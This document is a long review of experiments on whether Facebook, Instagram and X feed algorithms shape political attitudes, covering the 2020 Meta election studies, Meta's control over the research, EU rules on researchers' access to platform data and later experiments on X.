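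Segregation rose from the first audience to the second and again to the third. It was higher for posts from pages and groups than for posts from friends. Many more sites and stories had almost entirely conservative audiences than almost entirely liberal ones, and most of the misinformation circulated among conservatives.

These figures don't show how much of the division the algorithm caused. The algorithm chose which links to display, but people had chosen which pages to follow, and their past clicks influenced the algorithm's choices. The figures also don't show that one-sided news changes anyone's views. Links to political news made up just 3.9 percent of what users saw.

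### Newest posts first, and no reshares

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The experiment lasted three months and included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, counting the control groups, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

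Time on Facebook fell by 21 percent among people given the chronological feed, as Dean Eckles notes in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (2023). They spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so other recommenders partly replaced Facebook, as in the quitting trial.

The content of the Facebook feed also changed. The share of posts from people's own political side fell from 53.7 to 48.1 percent, and the share from the other side fell from 20.7 to 18.7 percent, while the share from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences rose. The share of uncivil posts fell by almost half, but the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, from a low starting point. Meta's algorithm had apparently been promoting like-minded and uncivil posts and demoting posts from untrustworthy sources.

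Guess and colleagues found no significant change in issue polarisation, affective polarisation or political knowledge. Some of the changes in content could still have been harmful, because their effects may have offset each other. For example, if incivility and falsehoods both make people more hostile to the other party, reducing one while increasing the other could leave hostility unchanged. Guess told Grossmann (2023), in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, that the net effect of so many simultaneous changes was difficult to predict.

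Another experiment removed from people's feeds every post that a friend, page or group had reshared. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions after three months, although critics often blame reshares for spreading inflammatory material. Time on Facebook fell by about 5 percent, based on the averages Iyer quotes. People saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan stories.

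They also knew less about recent events. Guess explained to Grossmann that most political news on Facebook arrives through reshares, and that more of it comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so removing reshares took away more true information than false. People who left Facebook in the quitting trial also knew less about the news. The surveys could therefore detect an effect of the feed on people's knowledge, even though they found none on their opinions.

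### Fewer posts from people's own side

Nyhan and colleagues tested whether echo chambers polarise people. For three months from 24 September 2020, Meta moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of randomly chosen participants, whether or not the posts were political. It used the strongest setting that didn't leave some feeds nearly empty. The analysis covers 23,377 people, including the control group.

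The average participant in the control group saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The average participant in the treatment group saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. The treatment cut the like-minded share by about a third, from 53.7 to 36.2 percent. The share from sources on the other side rose from 20.7 to 27.9 percent, and the share from sources on neither side rose more, from 25.6 to 35.9 percent.

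Participants partly counteracted the change. When a post from their own side appeared, they were more likely than the controls to click on, like, comment on or share it. They don't seem to have turned to like-minded media elsewhere, although this is based on what they reported.

None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed significantly, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity, positions on issues and belief in false claims. Exposure to like-minded sources had fallen by 0.77 SD, but seven of the eight estimated effects on attitudes were no larger than 0.03 SD. The eighth was 0.056 SD, with votes and opinions of candidates moving slightly closer to people's own side, the opposite of what the echo chamber theory predicts. Nyhan and colleagues also looked for effects in particular groups, such as people with extreme views or those who saw a lot of politics, but none of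 the 272 estimates was significant after correction for the number of tests.

The cut in like-minded posts was a large share of the feed but included little political content. Participants in the treatment group saw about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day. If 7 percent of those were political, as in the typical feed, the experiment removed only three or four political posts a day.

### No political ads, and fewer falsehoods

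Allcott and colleagues studied political ads, which are a more direct attempt to influence people. In their study, 17,444 of 36,906 Facebook users and 10,716 of 25,925 Instagram users had political ads removed for the six weeks before the election. About half of the treated Facebook users lost all political ads, and the other half lost only those that advertisers had targeted using their own data, such as lists of supporters. Users who lost all political ads saw non-political ads instead. The researchers had planned to continue into December, but Meta unexpectedly stopped running political ads once the election arrived.

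People in the Facebook control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week, though half saw about nine or fewer. The ads mostly reached people who already supported the party that paid for them. Among ads about the presidential race, 46 percent were meant to raise donations and only 26 percent were meant to persuade.

Removing the ads had no significant effect on knowledge, polarisation, participation, turnout, votes or opinions of Donald Trump. The opinions of Trump are especially useful here because they would show if everyone had shifted in the same direction, which polarisation would not. The confidence intervals rule out an effect on these opinions of more than 0.024 SD. There was also no detectable effect on Democrats or Republicans separately, which matters because the two groups mostly saw different ads and opposite effects could have cancelled out in the average.

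Allcott and colleagues found one apparent effect, which they conclude was probably chance. Among Facebook users who lost only targeted ads, the score for voting Trump, calculated as in the quitting trial, rose by 0.027. The rise was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes, and removing all political ads, including the targeted ones, had no such effect.

Even so, the ads may have been worth buying. The researchers calculate that an extra $1,000 of advertising for one party produced at most 30 net votes. An earlier study estimated that television ads produced about 6 votes per $1,000. Facebook ads could therefore have been several times as effective per dollar as television ads without this experiment detecting it.

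In the most recently published experiment, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) showed people about 70 percent less content from sources that repeatedly published falsehoods. This had no measurable effect on any of the outcomes they had specified in advance, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content.

In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu explains that the change was smaller than it sounds. The three-month experiment involved nearly 16,000 people, half of them in the treatment group. Untrustworthy sources accounted for only 1.1 percent of what the median Facebook user saw, and the experiment removed about three of the 250 posts a participant saw on Facebook each day. Twenty-three percent of Facebook users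 received nearly 80 percent of the content from these sources, but the estimates for heavy consumers are less precise.

The experiment also treated a source as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it at least twice, so any misleading material they missed stayed in people's feeds. During part of the trial, Meta was running emergency measures against falsehoods on ordinary feeds, which may have narrowed the difference between the groups.

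### How small an effect could the experiments have missed?

The confidence intervals show which effects the experiments can rule out.

Nyhan and colleagues rule out the possibility that reducing content from like-minded sources changed any of their eight main measures by 0.12 SD or more. A shift of 0.12 SD would turn an even split into about 55 to 45. The advertising experiment was more precise and excluded effects above 0.043 SD on both kinds of polarisation, a shift that would turn an even split into roughly 52 to 48. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against large, rapid changes in political attitudes, but they don't exclude a shift of one or two points, which could decide a close election.

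Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978, according to an estimate that Allcott and colleagues cite. An effect of 0.043 SD would equal about two years' growth. If Facebook had caused all of this growth, and changing the feed stopped it without reversing past growth, three months of the better feed would lower polarisation by only about 0.005 SD compared with the control group. None of these experiments could reliably detect an effect that small.

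Before he saw the results, Eckles predicted effects of 0.02 SD or less on the main survey outcomes he considered, and he thought the experiments would struggle to detect them. The smallest effect on affective polarisation that Nyhan and colleagues' sample would usually detect was 0.019 SD, about the size he predicted.

Eckles gives an interval of −0.005 to +0.030 SD for the effect of removing reshares on affective polarisation. This almost rules out the possibility that hiding them for three months makes people less hostile to the other party. Eckles had predicted a fall of 0.02 SD, and he acknowledges that he was wrong.

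That interval applies only to the people who took part. The published papers also weight their samples to resemble American users, which makes the estimates more representative but less precise. Weighting can change whether an effect is statistically significant. In the unweighted data, the chronological feed lowered knowledge of the news by 0.035 SD (interval −0.061 to −0.008), but the paper reports no significant change in political knowledge.

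Later research suggests that small effects exist. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking feeds and found that, on average, they reduced polarisation by 0.027 SD. An effect of that size falls within the interval from the advertising experiment. One of the five, which added posts from verified and politically balanced news sources to make up as much as 15 percent of the feed, reduced polarisation by 0.044 SD.

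### Why didn't attitudes change?

Meta emphasised the lack of an effect, writing in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that one of the changes had "no detectable impact on polarization, political attitudes or beliefs". Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* argues that the first papers reveal more about the limits of working with Meta than about the company's effect on politics. Two of the researchers, Stroud and Tucker, were less certain than either. They said in a joint statement in UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023) that changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change political attitudes, but that they didn't know why.

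Feeds may have little influence on what adults think about politics. Nyhan and colleagues point out that politics is a small part of most feeds, that feeds are a small part of the information people receive, and that persuasion is hard. A review by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues finds that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that those who see a lot tend to be strongly motivated to look for it. The panel surveys that followed the same Americans for years also suggest that most adults have settled views. On this reading, segregation on Facebook mostly reflects opinions people already held.

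The experiments may instead have come too late. By 2020 some participants had used Facebook for more than a decade, and three months of a different feed might not undo the effects of those years. Nyhan and colleagues accept that their design can't measure such accumulated effects. They found no sign that people who had joined more recently responded differently, which counts somewhat against the idea that Facebook mainly influences people when they are new to it. But this check was exploratory and included only existing users.

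Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content but, for ethical reasons, did not increase it. They note that an increase might polarise people more than a reduction depolarises them. According to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, researchers who ran a later experiment on X similarly suspected that first exposure to an algorithm has effects that persist after it is switched off.

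The election could have hidden an effect too. Allcott and colleagues suggest that ads might matter more earlier in a campaign, or in a race where voters know less about the candidates. By late 2020, most Americans had been hearing about Trump for years from many sources besides Facebook. But feeds can still change attitudes close to an election. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment on X in the months before a US election. Changing how many hostile partisan posts people saw shifted affective polarisation within a week by about as much as it normally changes in three years.

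That study selected posts for their hostility, whereas Nyhan and colleagues demoted everything from like-minded sources, including family photographs. This may be why that study found an effect and Nyhan and colleagues didn't. But it tested only partisan users of X's website. It also measured attitudes a day after the experiment ended, so the effect may have been brief.

All of the 2020 experiments took place in one country, the United States, where two hostile parties dominate politics. As in the quitting trial, participants' friends mostly kept using the platforms as before, so people with a chronological feed, for example, still saw posts that their friends had found through Meta's algorithm and shared.

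The platforms have also changed since then. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that findings about social media go out of date too quickly to apply to later versions of the platforms with much confidence. He points out that Instagram moved to a much more heavily algorithmic feed in 2021, under pressure from TikTok. In 2020 the algorithm mostly ranked posts from friends, pages and groups that people had chosen to follow. The 2020 experiments didn't test a feed that draws mainly on strangers' posts, which gives the recommender far more control over what people see.

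## Can research that needs a company's permission be relied on?

Meta paid for the 2020 experiments, altered the feeds, held the raw data and stood to gain from reassuring results. To keep that interest from influencing the findings, the academics agreed on rules with the company and appointed an outside observer to watch how the project worked.

### Who controlled what

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, describes how the study's academics were chosen. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker chose the other 15, and Meta had no veto. But Stroud and Tucker both chaired committees at Social Science One, a programme that gives researchers access to Facebook data, and they drew the first members from people who had worked with it. Meta therefore already knew many of the people on the team.

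Meta paid for the research, which cost about 20 million dollars according to CJR's *Meta let researchers study whether it stokes polarization. The results were polarizing* (2023). The academics took no money from the company, not even for student assistants or time off from teaching.

NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned the participants. Meta recorded what they did on the platforms, and its staff wrote the code that turned those records into tables. The academics checked the code, looked at anonymised samples or totals on a shared screen and, where possible, repeated the analysis on a secure Meta system. They never had the raw records on their own computers, so they could more easily catch a mistake in the analysis than a gap in the data.

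The team registered a plan for each paper in advance, so readers can see where the researchers departed from it. For example, Allcott and colleagues planned to measure people's earlier use of the platforms over 90 days, but technical limits reduced this to 30.

Meta's researchers helped design the studies and co-authored the papers, but named academics had the final say over each plan and paper. The company reviewed the proposals for legal, privacy and practical problems before anyone analysed data. It could also read the finished papers, but request changes only to protect confidential or personal information. Meta therefore had no right to block an unwelcome result, although it could turn down a study before it began.

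### Independence by permission

The observer was Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, whom Meta did not pay. He attended 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews with members of the team. He published his verdict in *Science*, and Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about it in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Wagner judged the studies rigorous, ethical and trustworthy, but concluded that the project should not be a model for others because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta".

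In his view, independent research should not depend entirely on the company for funding, and researchers should have the raw data. The project met neither condition. Researchers should also be able to learn from insiders how the platform works and to influence which papers come first. The project's record on these two conditions was mixed.

Some of the academics wanted to invent features that might reduce polarisation, but Meta would not let them. The experiments could remove reshares or put the newest posts first, but couldn't test a feed designed to make people less hostile. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge later tested alternative rankings and found a small reduction in polarisation, so Meta's restriction may have limited what the project could find.

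Researchers working on one paper asked Meta for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data, and that another paper in the project was using a different kind of it. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. He did see them offer plenty of advice about methods.

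Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. The order may have been innocent, since experiments are quicker to analyse and leading journals like them. But it meant the first headlines were about Facebook not polarising people.

The case for the partnership is that the experiment could not have happened without it. Allcott and colleagues argue that the public would have doubted research by Meta's employees alone, and that outsiders faced legal obstacles to getting the data. Wagner agrees that the academics could not have done this work any other way at the time. Only Meta could change the feeds of tens of thousands of consenting users and link their activity to repeated surveys. Meta adds that the team collected data during the election, while that was still possible, and that an archive at the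 University of Michigan would hold anonymised data for others to reanalyse. According to Wagner, some of the academics were also long-standing critics of the company.

The safeguards make it unlikely that Meta distorted the published estimates. They do much less to prevent a useful question from going unasked, or the company from changing its platform halfway through a study.

### What happens when the control group's feed changes?

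In 2024, critics pointed out that Meta had changed Facebook's ranked feed during an experiment that used it as the control. Guess and colleagues ran the experiment, which tested chronological feeds, from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Immediately after the election, Meta made temporary changes to the ranked feed to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues count 63 of these "break-glass" measures in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). For part of the experiment, then, the chronological feed was compared with an unusually strict algorithm. Guess and colleagues did not report the changes in their paper.

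Guess and colleagues had found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using separate data on Facebook users' views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of views fell by around 24 percent during the emergency period. They argue that the emergency measures may therefore explain a considerable part of the gap between the feeds.

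A rough calculation suggests how large that part might be. The emergency period, which Bagchi and colleagues date from 3 November, covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days, or 56 percent. Set the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content at 100, which puts the ranked feed at 59.1. If the measures reduced the ranked feed's share by 24 percent on those 51 days and did not affect the chronological feed, the ordinary algorithm would have averaged:

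59.1 ÷ (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.76) ≈ 68

The gap would then be about 32 percent instead of 41. On these assumptions, the ordinary algorithm also showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have, but the reduction was smaller than the paper implied.

The 24 percent figure is uncertain. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that they defined untrustworthy sources differently from the original study, that the two periods don't match exactly, and that a surge of election falsehoods could have affected their estimate.

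In their reply, Guess and colleagues said they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that readers should not assume the results apply to other periods. They said their overall conclusions still stood, and noted that the original paper had warned that a different ranking system might give different results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* also reports a disagreement about disclosure. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the measures, while Wagner told him that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

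Despite the measures, users were still randomly assigned to their feeds, so the experiment correctly estimates the effect of replacing the feed Facebook was running at the time with a chronological one. But most people want to know about the ordinary algorithm. If that algorithm makes users more hostile than the emergency version did, the experiment understates how much switching it off would reduce hostility. With a dated record of ranking changes, researchers could analyse the weeks before and after each change separately, but the public doesn't know the timing or exact effects of most of the 63 measures.

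The problem affects the three-month feed experiments from 2020 more than the trials that removed political ads or paid people to quit. Those trials covered the weeks before the election, so measures that began afterwards could have had little influence on them.

Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company could adjust its algorithm to look better while researchers are studying it. They have no evidence that Meta did so, and Meta's measures had another obvious purpose. But platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms, even though researchers have to register their plans in advance.

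### Meta's account of the results

Under the rules, the academics controlled the papers but not what Meta said about them. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, wrote that the studies added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". Wagner told Hendrix that some of Clegg's claims went beyond the papers. He also objected to the word "alone", on the grounds that no serious researcher had argued that social media was the only cause. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker protested.

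*Science* also disagreed with Clegg's interpretation. According to CJR, Meta asked the journal to add a question mark to its headline for the collected papers, "Wired to Split", and the journal replied that its presentation was fair. Meta had a reasonable case, because none of the experiments had shown that the feed was splitting people.

Meta did not repeat the project for the 2024 election. The researcher Jonathan Stray, quoted in Tech Policy Press, reported that the company did "not have plans to allow" another wave of election research that year. Meta also announced that CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram, would close in August 2024. Researchers complained that its replacement, the Meta Content Library, did less and was open to fewer people. Munger doubts the partnership could happen again, because the climate at technology companies has changed since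 it began.

This is a particular problem for research on preference drift, which depends on repeating the same measurements for years. Even the critics of the 2020 study relied on a Meta dataset, and when they published, the company had not updated it since 2022.

### Research without the company's cooperation

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot is changing a tenant's views on rent control. They can survey her, but they also need to know what the chatbot told her.

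A browser extension, a small program added to a web browser, can record a user's conversation as it appears on screen. It can also change what the user sees, so researchers can use it for experiments. The experiment on X used an extension to vary the number of hostile partisan posts people saw, without X's cooperation. But an extension on a laptop misses what the user does in the phone app, and it can stop working when the company redesigns its site. Companies can also resist outside data collection. CJR reports that Meta disabled the accounts of some researchers who tried to gather their own data.

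She could instead donate her data by downloading her past ChatGPT conversations and giving the file to researchers. It would contain the chatbot's replies as well as her questions, and might go back years to models no longer in use. A download from a social media platform is often less useful, because it may record what she liked or posted without listing everything in her feed. Donated files also leave out conversations she has deleted, and people willing to share their chats may differ from those who refuse. The files don't show what she wanted before she first used the chatbot, so researchers would need an earlier survey that asked her.

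A survey panel with tracking requires less of the tenant but also records less. In the 2020 project, volunteers could earn up to 90 dollars for installing software on their phones and computers for three months. The software recorded which apps and websites they used and for how long, but not what they did inside an app or anything about a web page beyond the site's name. Similar software would show that the tenant spent 12 minutes on ChatGPT, but not whether she asked about rent control or a recipe. Researchers could use this data to compare heavy and light users, or to check whether people who quit one platform move to another, but not to find out which side a chatbot's answers favor.

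The company that runs a chatbot has the fullest record of conversations on its own service, including those of people who would never join a study. The study of political conversations with Claude used such data. The company can also run randomised experiments on its users. But its logs don't show what users do on rival services, how they vote, or what they want but never mention. Outsiders also usually can't check the analysis against the original conversations.

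The company also decides what to publish. According to a Washington Post report quoted by Tech Policy Press, documents leaked by the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen showed that internal research had found ways to reduce the spread of polarisation, and that executives often declined to use them. The public learned of this research only through the leak. Even if every study a company publishes is accurate, the published studies may give a misleading picture if the company withholds the unwelcome ones.

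### A legal right to data

European law now gives researchers a way to demand data that a company would rather not share. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union, once the European Commission has designated them. Article 40(12) covers data that is already publicly accessible, and Article 40(4) lets "vetted" researchers request internal data.

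Researchers who want platforms' internal data must belong to a research institution, publish their results free of charge, and study either "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public debate, or the steps that platforms take against those risks (European Commission, 2025). National regulators, not the companies, decide who qualifies. A study of whether recommenders influence voting could probably qualify, but it is less clear that a slow change in what people want from housing policy would count as a systemic risk.

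The process has started slowly. *If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes a team that requested TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and was rejected the following February. The application had failed on five of seven points, including proof of the researchers' status and their independence from commercial interests. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026, but none had obtained data. That month the Commission and national regulators met the platforms to help the first requests progress (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

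By September at least one organisation had obtained vetted access. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was using it to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

Companies have also resisted the easier route, which gives researchers access to public data. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the Commission found that X had delayed reviews, set tight quotas and blocked researchers from collecting data themselves. The Commission also rejected X's narrow reading of "systemic risk", and this may help researchers whose subject is less obviously a systemic risk than election interference.

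Article 40 gives researchers a right to data but doesn't let them run experiments on a platform. They might be able to obtain the results of tests the platform has already run, but they can't make it give half its users a chronological feed. They would still need the company's cooperation or a browser extension to do that.

The law is only beginning to cover chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional obligations (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the designation clearly covers ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unclear whether it also covers ordinary chat, where the model may answer without searching the web. They argue that chat could count as a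 "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, which would strengthen a researcher's case for requesting data about it.

If the tenant asks ChatGPT for the latest rent rules in her city, it will probably search the web, and the law should cover data about that search. If she asks whether rent control is fair, it may answer without searching, and researchers can't yet be sure they have a right to data about that answer.

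## Does switching a feed algorithm off undo what switching it on did?

In 2023, X let its users choose between two feeds, so researchers could run a feed experiment without the company's cooperation. The "Following" tab showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The default "For you" tab used an algorithm that reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on one tab or the other for about seven weeks.

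The 2020 experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram switched the algorithm off for people who had been using it. In the experiment on X, about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could also test the effect of switching the algorithm on.

### Two experiments in one

The survey company YouGov recruited people who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed surveys before and after the seven weeks. Each person had an equal, random chance of getting either feed, whichever they had used before. About half therefore kept their usual feed and served as a control group for those assigned to switch.

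Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched the algorithm on with those who left it off. Among the 3,759 who had been using the algorithm, they compared those who switched it off with those who left it on.

Switching the algorithm on made people's answers about policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 SD on an index combining all these questions (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off had no detectable effect. The estimate was 0.017 SD, still in the conservative direction, with an interval of about −0.03 to +0.06.

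The table gives the raw results for all four groups, in percent. The Republican issues in the first row include inflation, immigration and crime.

| | Kept chronological feed | Switched algorithm on | Kept algorithm | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of priorities that were Republican issues | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Called criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
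| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

After seven weeks, the people who had switched the algorithm on answered much like those who had been using it all along. This is consistent with an effect that appears within weeks and then lasts. But people had chosen their original feeds, so the resemblance could be partly a coincidence.

Policy priorities come closest to a preference, because they concern what people want the government to deal with. They shifted by 0.11 SD (interval 0.02 to 0.20). Even this shift could reflect a change in beliefs, since someone may give crime a higher priority after reading posts that convince her it is rising.

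Party loyalty and affective polarisation did not change in either experiment. In a University of St.Gallen summary, the researchers suggest that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

### How followed accounts could preserve the effect

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect of switching on may last because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Political activists wrote 27.3 percent of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5 percent in the chronological one. The corresponding shares were 11.3 and 26.7 percent for news organisations, and 17.1 and 14.6 percent for conservative posts. Liberal posts were more common than conservative ones in both feeds, but the algorithm increased their share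 by only about one percentage point. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports a similar tilt in February 2023, when Twitter's algorithmic feed showed right-leaning accounts more often than expected from follower numbers.

People then followed some of the accounts they had discovered. The researchers collected the public follow lists of 2,387 participants. Among former users of the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who left it off. The increase was largest for conservative activists. Follows of liberal accounts and news outlets did not clearly change.

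These follows also change the chronological feed, which shows whatever a user's followed accounts post. Suppose a woman sees a widely shared post by an anti-immigration activist in "For you" and follows him. If she later goes back to "Following", his posts will still appear there. The extension data support this. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in those of people who had left it off (interval 2.6 to 15.5).

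The same mechanism would explain why switching the algorithm off had so little effect. Long-time users of the algorithm kept following the accounts they had found through it, so posts from conservative activists stayed in their feeds.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the main effect. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end. If a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, the 9-point estimate rests on about 150 people. The researchers also did not randomise whom people followed, so some people may have become more conservative for another reason and then followed conservative activists. Opinions might also last without any influence from the feed, because people who have made up their minds seldom reconsider.

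The experiment also did not switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. A stricter trial could randomly divide users of the chronological feed into three groups. One would keep that feed, one would use the algorithm for fourteen weeks, and one would use the algorithm for seven weeks and then switch back. If the people who switched back still differed from those who had kept the chronological feed throughout, the effect would have outlasted their use of the algorithm. Asking a random half of the people who switched back to unfollow the accounts they had added would show whether those accounts were sustaining the effect.

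### What a removal experiment can miss

An experiment that switches an algorithm off can't detect changes that have already become permanent, and neither can the trials that paid people to quit Facebook. Finding no effect from removing the algorithm therefore doesn't show that exposure to it had no effect. If Gauthier and colleagues had studied only the 3,759 people who started with the algorithm, they would probably have concluded that X's feed did not influence political opinions.

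We also don't know whether Facebook's algorithm had a lasting effect that the 2020 experiment missed, because nobody ran the reverse experiment, in which people without the algorithm switch it on. The X results can't explain why the chronological feed left affective polarisation on Facebook unchanged, since on X even switching the algorithm on didn't change it. Which outcome is measured may matter as much as the direction of the switch, because a polarisation score can miss a shift that both parties share.

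Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people follow may also explain why quitting a platform sometimes has political effects when changing the feed does not. Someone who quits Facebook stops seeing the pages she follows, but she would still see them in a chronological feed. The comparison is only suggestive, because the evidence that quitting changes political views is mixed.

### How firm is the result?

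The experiment on switching the algorithm on had only about 600 people in each group. The researchers chose the overall sample size to fit their budget, without first calculating how many people they would need. Judging by the width of the confidence interval, the smallest effect the experiment would usually detect is about 0.12 SD, the same size as the effect it found. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, an experiment this precise would find a significant effect in the right direction only about one time in five, and any such estimate would be at least 0.085 SD. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

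Several of the separate results are also close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no true effect. It was 0.016 for policy priorities, 0.026 for the Trump investigations and 0.007 for views on the war in Ukraine. The combined index, with a P value of 0.004, is more convincing because it replaces many tests with one.

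A significant effect and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other, so the effects of switching the algorithm on and off need to be compared directly. If switching it off exactly reversed the effect of switching it on, the two estimates would add up to about zero. They add up to 0.14 SD, nearly three times the standard error (the typical size of a chance error), so this departure from zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

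Self-selection is harder to rule out. Random assignment made the groups within each experiment comparable, but the two experiments involved different kinds of people, because choosing the chronological feed took deliberate action. Those who had chosen it were slightly older and more likely to have a degree, to be white and to use X for serious news. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits did not remove the contrast, but the researchers concede that people who want more control over their feed may also react differently to what the algorithm shows them.

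Many of these people had probably used the algorithmic feed before, since it was the default, so the experiment may not measure the effect of first exposure. If earlier exposure had already changed their views, the effect on someone new to the feed could be larger. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), notes that the study covers only frequent users of X, not newcomers, and that nobody knows whether the effect lasts, grows or fades in the long term.

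Imperfect compliance is a smaller concern. About 85 percent of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and data from the extension showed 89 percent of its users on the right one. Non-compliance usually weakens an effect, so it is unlikely to have created this one. People who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out than those who did not (22.7 percent against 20.9 percent), but the researchers' checks suggest that dropout does not explain the results.

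Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to test this reliably. If the difference is real, the effect on a whole population would depend on its political make-up. The results describe X only as it was in summer 2023, about a year before its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump.

### When removing posts does change attitudes

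The browser-extension experiment on hostile posts, which *Science* published in November 2025, also took place on X, but in this experiment removal had an effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 presidential campaign. When a participant opened the "For you" feed, the extension sent the posts to a language model, which scored the political ones on eight characteristics, such as animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

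After three days without changes, the researchers altered some of the feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. The day after each experiment ended, everyone rated from 0 to 100 how warmly they felt towards people in the opposing party.

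People who saw 91 percent fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer than their control group (interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw 23 percent more felt 2.5 points colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). Both results only just reached significance, but a fluke is less likely because they came from separate groups of people and went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Most participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience on X, so they probably weren't just giving answers they thought the researchers wanted.

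The result may differ from that of the on/off experiment partly because the extension moved hostile posts down no matter who wrote them, including posts from accounts the user followed. Switching to the chronological feed removes the algorithm but keeps those accounts. If followed accounts preserve the algorithm's effect, hiding the posts themselves should have more impact than changing how the feed orders them.

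Feelings towards the other party may also depend more than policy opinions do on what someone has just read. During the experiment, short surveys in the feed found that people who saw fewer hostile posts were less angry and sad, and people who saw more were angrier and sadder. The final survey found no clear difference in these emotions. If animosity fades almost as quickly, removing its source for a week could reveal an effect, but neither experiment would show a lasting change in what people want.

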